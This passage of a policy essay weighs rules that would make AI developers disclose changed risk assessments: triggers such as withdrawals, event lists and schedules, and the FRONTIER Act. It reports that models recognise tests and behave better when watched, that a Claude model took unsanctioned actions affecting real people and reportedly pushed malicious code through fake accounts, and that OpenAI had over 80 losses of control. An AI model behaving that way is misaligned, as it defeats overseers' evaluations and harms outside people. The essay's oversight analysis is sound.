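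- Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The system has collected well over a million reports.

The chemical example is encouraging, but it also shows how much companies had withheld when they were already required to report.

For AI, the law could bar anyone from using a promptly made revision as evidence that the earlier assessment was dishonest, while still allowing the court to see earlier test results and emails. This would protect a company that changed its mind, but not one that had known all along that its assessment was wrong. The main weakness is that lawyers could claim in every case that the company had known, so the protection would shorten some lawsuits without preventing them. A broader immunity would prevent more lawsuits, but a developer could then hide a problem for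 a year and escape liability by disclosing it just before someone else did.

But candour can also improve a company's reputation. Mowshowitz felt slightly more positive about Anthropic after reading its August report, despite the alarming contents, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He made this conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. A reader who later discovered such an omission would presumably trust the next report much less.

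### Tests that a model can recognise

All these measures are meant to bring the published assessment closer to what the developer believes, but the developer may be wrong. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model was less likely to act deceptively when its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

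Suppose a developer starts with a 10% estimate that its model is severely misaligned. Its test catches a misaligned model 90% of the time, as long as the model doesn't recognise the test, and never wrongly accuses an aligned one. If $d$ is the chance that a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is:

$$P = \frac{0.1 \times [1 - 0.9(1 - d)]}{0.1 \times [1 - 0.9(1 - d)] + 0.9}$$

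The probability of misalignment falls from 10% to about 1.1% if models never recognise the test, but only to about 8.4% if they recognise it 80% of the time. If the second case were true, a developer that believed the first could honestly publish 1.1%, file every notice on time and still understate the risk by a factor of more than seven.

If the developer later learned that models usually recognise the test, its estimate of misalignment would rise even though the model had done nothing new. A disclosure rule should cover that change and could also require developers to publish how they measured recognition. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so that measurement could also be wrong.

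The August report's table of contents lists another limitation, that models' covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well find mistakes that people have missed, but its reassurance is weak evidence that it behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking.

Outside evaluators are independent, but their tests are not necessarily better, since a model could recognise those too. A model is less likely to have staged the behaviour found in records of real use, unless it suspects a test there too. But these records become available only after people have started relying on the model, and they can't show how it would behave in situations that haven't come up yet.

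## Possible triggers tested on the same cases

A disclosure rule needs a trigger that a developer can recognise at the time and that an outsider can check afterwards. Five kinds of trigger cover most of the options:

- Rating change: the developer adopts a rating that differs from the last one it published for the same risk.
- Withdrawal: the officers who approved an assessment conclude that people should no longer rely on it, or on an important claim in it. They must decide without unreasonable delay, and a published explanation of an incident counts as an assessment.
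- Researcher's test: the developer learns something that isn't public and that a reasonable outside safety researcher, having read the last assessment, would very probably consider important to the overall risk.
- Event list: a safeguard described in a published assessment turns out not to have been running, a model gains unauthorised access to a real outside system, or the developer finds that a model has crossed one of its capability thresholds.
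- Calendar: the developer publishes a full report every six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days earlier, and nothing in between.

Under every trigger except the calendar, the developer would have four business days to publish a short notice. In this comparison, the rule applies to every large developer, whether or not its shares are listed. The table shows what each trigger would have required for six changes from 2025 and 2026. "Next report" means the public would have had to wait for the next scheduled report.

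| Change | Rating change | Withdrawal | Researcher's test | Event list | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic raises its misalignment rating to "low" | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Next report |
| Anthropic becomes less sure that its models are below the research threshold | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Weapons filters were off for contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Next report |
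| Anthropic changes its explanation of the July incidents | No | Yes | Yes | No | Next report |
| METR disagrees about the research threshold, and Anthropic keeps its view | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| OpenAI, a private company, rates its models "Critical" for cybersecurity | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Next report |

### The disputed results

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating of "very low". It could therefore argue that it had nothing to withdraw. The better reading is probably that officers who choose a new rating would no longer publish the old one. If the rule doesn't settle this point, a developer could avoid most notices by calling its old rating defensible.

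The loss of confidence about automated research is harder to catch. Anthropic's finding that its models were below the threshold stayed the same. Its risk rating rose from "very low" to "low", so a rating trigger would have produced a notice, but this was partly luck, because with slightly broader ratings the same loss of confidence would not have changed the rating.

The reporting schedule did lead to a report in August, but the public version left out Anthropic's view that it might already have passed the threshold. A schedule therefore needs to cover content as well as dates, for example by requiring the company to state how confident it is in each main finding and what would change its mind.

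METR's November disagreement with Anthropic is disputed for a different reason. A safety researcher would certainly want to know about it, but METR had already published it, so Anthropic had little left to disclose except the evidence it had redacted. Another disagreement concerns AISI's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. If it was awareness, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

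Reviewers don't always have the right to publish, so it would make sense to add their objections to the event list. The event would be a written statement, from a reviewer with access to private evidence, that an important claim is wrong or unsupported. Such a statement has a clear date and doesn't require the developer to agree. The developer could publish its reply in the same notice. The main drawback is that developers would have another reason to choose reviewers who rarely object.

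OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a rating change only if a new model's first rating counts as a change. The event list covers it either way, because it includes any crossed threshold. But the rating concerns a dangerous capability, so a rule limited to misalignment would not cover it. If the rule were part of securities law, every entry in the row would be "No" until OpenAI listed its shares.

### What each trigger would have changed in practice

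A trigger is useful only if the public learns something sooner. If Anthropic's staff had noticed the missing weapons filters by April 30, 2026, a notice would have been due on May 6, 100 days before the company told the public. If they recognised the problem only in August, no trigger would have gained much time. The scheduled February report had already come out while the filters were off, without disclosing the problem.

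Anthropic briefly corrected its explanation of the July incidents on August 31. If it reached its conclusion that day, it met a four-day deadline, and the withdrawal trigger would not have made it disclose any sooner. If disclosure were required only on a fixed schedule, it could have waited until mid-February 2027, about five and a half months later. Under the researcher's test, the disclosure period might have begun earlier in August, when the company first had private evidence against its explanation, but outsiders don't know when that was.

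Anthropic had given the July explanation in a letter to Congress as well as in the blog post, calling the incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, and Dario Amodei has accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A withdrawal notice should identify each important place where the company made the claim, including letters to officials, because people who read the letter may never see a corrected blog post.

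### False alarms and discretion

The researcher's test catches more of the six changes than any other trigger, but it would probably also produce the most false alarms. Suppose a developer makes $N$ safety findings in a year, of which $M$ really matter to the overall risk. If a trigger catches a share $c$ of the important findings and wrongly catches a share $f$ of the others, the number of notices is:

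$$\text{notices} = cM + f(N - M)$$

If 10 of 200 findings are important, a cautious company applying the researcher's test might flag 90% of the important findings and 10% of the others. It would publish 28 notices, 19 of them false alarms. A company using the withdrawal trigger and the event list might flag 70% and 1%. It would publish about nine notices, only two of them false alarms, but would miss three important findings instead of one. These numbers are invented, but the general problem is real. Most safety findings are minor, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than notices about important findings.

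The other triggers can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's June 2026 correction to its system card, which apparently changed only the wording, could have counted as a rating change. An event list that included every loss of control would have been worse. OpenAI would have had to issue a notice for each of the more than 80 losses of control it had during testing, and few people would read them all. A company could combine minor events of the same kind in a monthly notice, as long as it reported serious ones at once.

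An event list leaves the developer the least discretion when something happens, but somebody has to write it in advance. A regulator writing one in 2025 might well have included missing safeguards and crossed thresholds. It would have been less likely to anticipate the most important lesson of the following summer, that audits before release could give no warning of severe misalignment.

Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later. It similarly criticized OpenAI's proposals for AI law for specifying the override of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds and methods of measurement.

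On this evidence, the best combination is the withdrawal trigger, the event list and the calendar, with reviewers' objections added to the list. It would catch five of the six changes within days, counting the higher misalignment rating as a withdrawal. The other change, the loss of confidence about automated research, would not be disclosed until the next report, and then only if the report had to state the company's confidence.

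The researcher's test would still help decide which claims are important enough to withdraw and what a scheduled report must contain. It would be less powerful in that role than as a separate trigger, because a company whose officers never reached a conclusion could stay silent between reports. Someone who thinks developers are likely to avoid reaching conclusions might reasonably accept more false alarms to reduce that risk.

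### What Anthropic has promised and proposed

In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic promised "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published them. The promise came in a document about incidents, so the criteria may cover only new incidents and not changes in how the company judges old ones. In that case they would be a kind of event list, and would have covered the four break-ins but not the new explanation of them, which was the main news in September.

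Anthropic has also proposed industry-wide rules in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, which would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. The proposal goes beyond the laws of California and New York, but it mainly sets a reporting schedule, so a changed assessment of an existing model would reach the public in the next report. Anthropic seems to have pressed for public disclosure in private as well. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites the news outlet Punchbowl, three senators' plans for an AI bill stalled partly because Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly. The company also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

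The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is less helpful on this point. Politico published it on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it to the department. The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, and a risk counts only if it threatens harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

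The 72-hour rule would not have applied to Anthropic's August rating, because a rise from "very low" to "low" is far from an imminent risk of this size, or to the filter gap, which was already closed. The periodic evaluations could have identified both, but only when the next one was due. The deadline also runs from the end of the evaluator's work, so if an assessment took three months, a danger that the developer had recognised at the start might go unreported for all of that time.

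Most of the criticism was about other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, although the draft would override much state law. This would matter for changed assessments because, if a new kind of evidence became important, as happened in the summer of 2026, only Congress could add it to the rules. Hashim also calls the draft's provisions on containment failures and automated research useful, and several of the year's revisions occurred in those areas.

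Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended common federal standards for "public disclosure of testing and incident reporting" and said that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz thought these were marginal changes to a fundamentally wrong bill. Disclosure of testing would cover a changed assessment only if the developer had to disclose tests it ran after release, and it is unclear from Cimino's statement whether it would have to.

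A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of stronger legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. None of the headings is about revising an old assessment. A duty to assess risk would cover revisions only if it were continuing rather than applied once per model.

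Embedded evaluators could make more difference, because they would be inside the company when its staff changed their minds. If the law gave them the right, they could report the change without waiting for a formal conclusion. Amodei calls the essay an early outline, so it would be unfair to expect a finished trigger in it. Its proposal is also the one most likely to change as Congress takes it up.

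### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal closest to a withdrawal notice is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

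Between these reports, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining any of the following:

1. Its earlier finding that the risk was acceptable is "no longer valid".
2. The corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough.
3. Something the developer stated in its formal response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

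New information can be enough to require a report, so the bill would cover an existing model that had not changed. It also avoids the main weakness of a withdrawal trigger, because the verifier decides, not the officers who approved the original assessment. If METR had been Anthropic's licensed verifier in November 2026, Anthropic's disagreement could not have prevented a report. But METR still thought the catastrophic risk was low, so its view about the research threshold might not have been enough to require one.

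The standard is demanding. A risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, accounting for probability and size. A developer could raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low", or higher, while the benefits still outweighed the risk. The August change would then trigger a report only if the developer had repeated its old rating in a formal response to the verifier. The filter gap would be easier to cover if the developer had stated in such a response that the filters were running.

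The larger problem is that the report might not reach the public. The verifier would send it to the government and the developer, and state attorneys general could ask to receive it. The bill requires developers to publish redacted versions of the regular reports within 30 days of receiving them, but this requirement does not cover the supplemental ones. If the verifier withdrew its finding just after a regular report, the government would know within a week, while the public might wait six months for the next report and another month for the developer to publish it. That is about as long as the longest wait under Anthropic's current policy.

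Another clause might require public disclosure sooner. A developer would have 30 days to publish a justification for any "material modification" of its safety framework, which the bill defines to include "a significant change in the assessment, mitigation, or management of catastrophic risk" under the framework. Read broadly, this definition covers a significantly higher risk rating, so the developer would have to explain the new rating publicly, but a narrow reading would cover only changes in how the developer carries out its assessments.

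The broad reading fits the words "carried out pursuant to such framework", which seem to cover actual assessments as well as the method for making them. The narrow reading fits the structure of the definition, which is about changes to the framework, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these modifications simply as framework modifications. The Commerce Department would have to write criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and could settle the question then. Adopting the broad reading in those criteria could do more for public disclosure of changed assessments than the rest of the bill.

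The bill would handle incidents better than California's law does. It counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives developers 72 hours to report it confidentially. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would probably have qualified. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident or another significant change in risk. Penalties could reach \$1 million for each day of a violation, so a response to the verifier that was 30 days late could cost \$30 million.

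In another respect the bill could be a step backwards. It bans knowingly false or misleading statements in the reports that accompany new or modified models. It also penalises material misrepresentations or omissions in the largest developers' formal responses to a verifier's report, and false information in a developer's registration. None of these provisions covers a voluntary risk report, but California's ban does. The bill would override closely related state laws, which its sponsors say include California's, New York's and Illinois's, so there might be less protection against outdated statements in voluntary risk reports than there is now.

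Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made a more general version of this objection to an earlier draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would leave the country worse off overall.

### Academic proposals for reporting to government

Some researchers want developers to report more to governments without having to publish everything. Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should give safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. They emphasised that this information must be up to date, so in principle their proposal covers a changed assessment. But somebody would still have to decide which changes were safety-critical, so the proposal has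 the same difficulties as the researcher's test.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that occur after people start using a model. They argue that even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every bad outcome, and that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems the reports uncovered without new powers over AI. Because this event list is built around harm, it would have included the break-ins at outside organisations if the definition covered harm during tests, but not a loss of confidence in those tests. It would help with misalignment assessments mostly indirectly, because a growing file of incidents would make an unchanged rating harder to defend.

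The table summarises how far each proposal would go.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Would it reach a changed assessment of an existing model? | Who would learn of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promised criteria | Apparently not published yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's June framework | Calendar | Yes, in the next report | The public |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Periodic evaluation, or an imminent danger | Only at the next evaluation, unless an evaluator finds an imminent danger | The Commerce Department, for imminent dangers |
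| Amodei's outline | Required assessments and embedded evaluators | Yes, if the duty to assess is a continuing one | Depends on the legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier's withdrawal of a finding, plus a calendar | Yes, if the verifier withdraws its finding | Government within seven days; the public perhaps months later |
| Kolt and colleagues | Safety-critical information | Yes, in principle | Government, industry and civil society |
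| Bommasani and colleagues | Harm after release | Not without an adverse event | Depends on the system |

### Objections about burden and capture

The White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Only developers with over \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

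This answers the worry about start-ups but not the one about how much each covered company would have to write. A withdrawal notice of a few paragraphs takes almost no work compared with a full risk report, since the company has already done the analysis. The researcher's test would take more work, because staff would have to consider every finding and record why they did or didn't report it. The burden is therefore a good reason to prefer some triggers to others, but a weak one for having none.

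The charge of regulatory capture is that companies are proposing rules that would benefit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied that phrase to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals. Large companies can afford compliance staff that smaller rivals can't, and rules that restrict new models may protect whoever is already ahead. A duty to withdraw outdated claims seems less open to this charge than a licence or a speed limit, because it would most burden companies that have published a lot, and Anthropic has published more than its main competitors.

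Critics who want stronger regulation have a different concern about capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. By the same reasoning, the officers of a company about to go public should not decide when its safety claims have expired. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier addresses this concern better than the leaked draft's self-certified evaluator. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that under the draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

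A licensed verifier could also be captured by the developer, which would choose and pay it. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and possible loss of the licence to limit this risk. It would also give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. That immunity would make verifiers easier to recruit and let them report bad news without fear of being sued, but it would also protect a verifier that had carelessly missed a problem.

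None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses and that their leaders support AI legislation, though the White House may not. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could fix its main gap on changed assessments by requiring developers to publish a redacted summary of each supplemental report.
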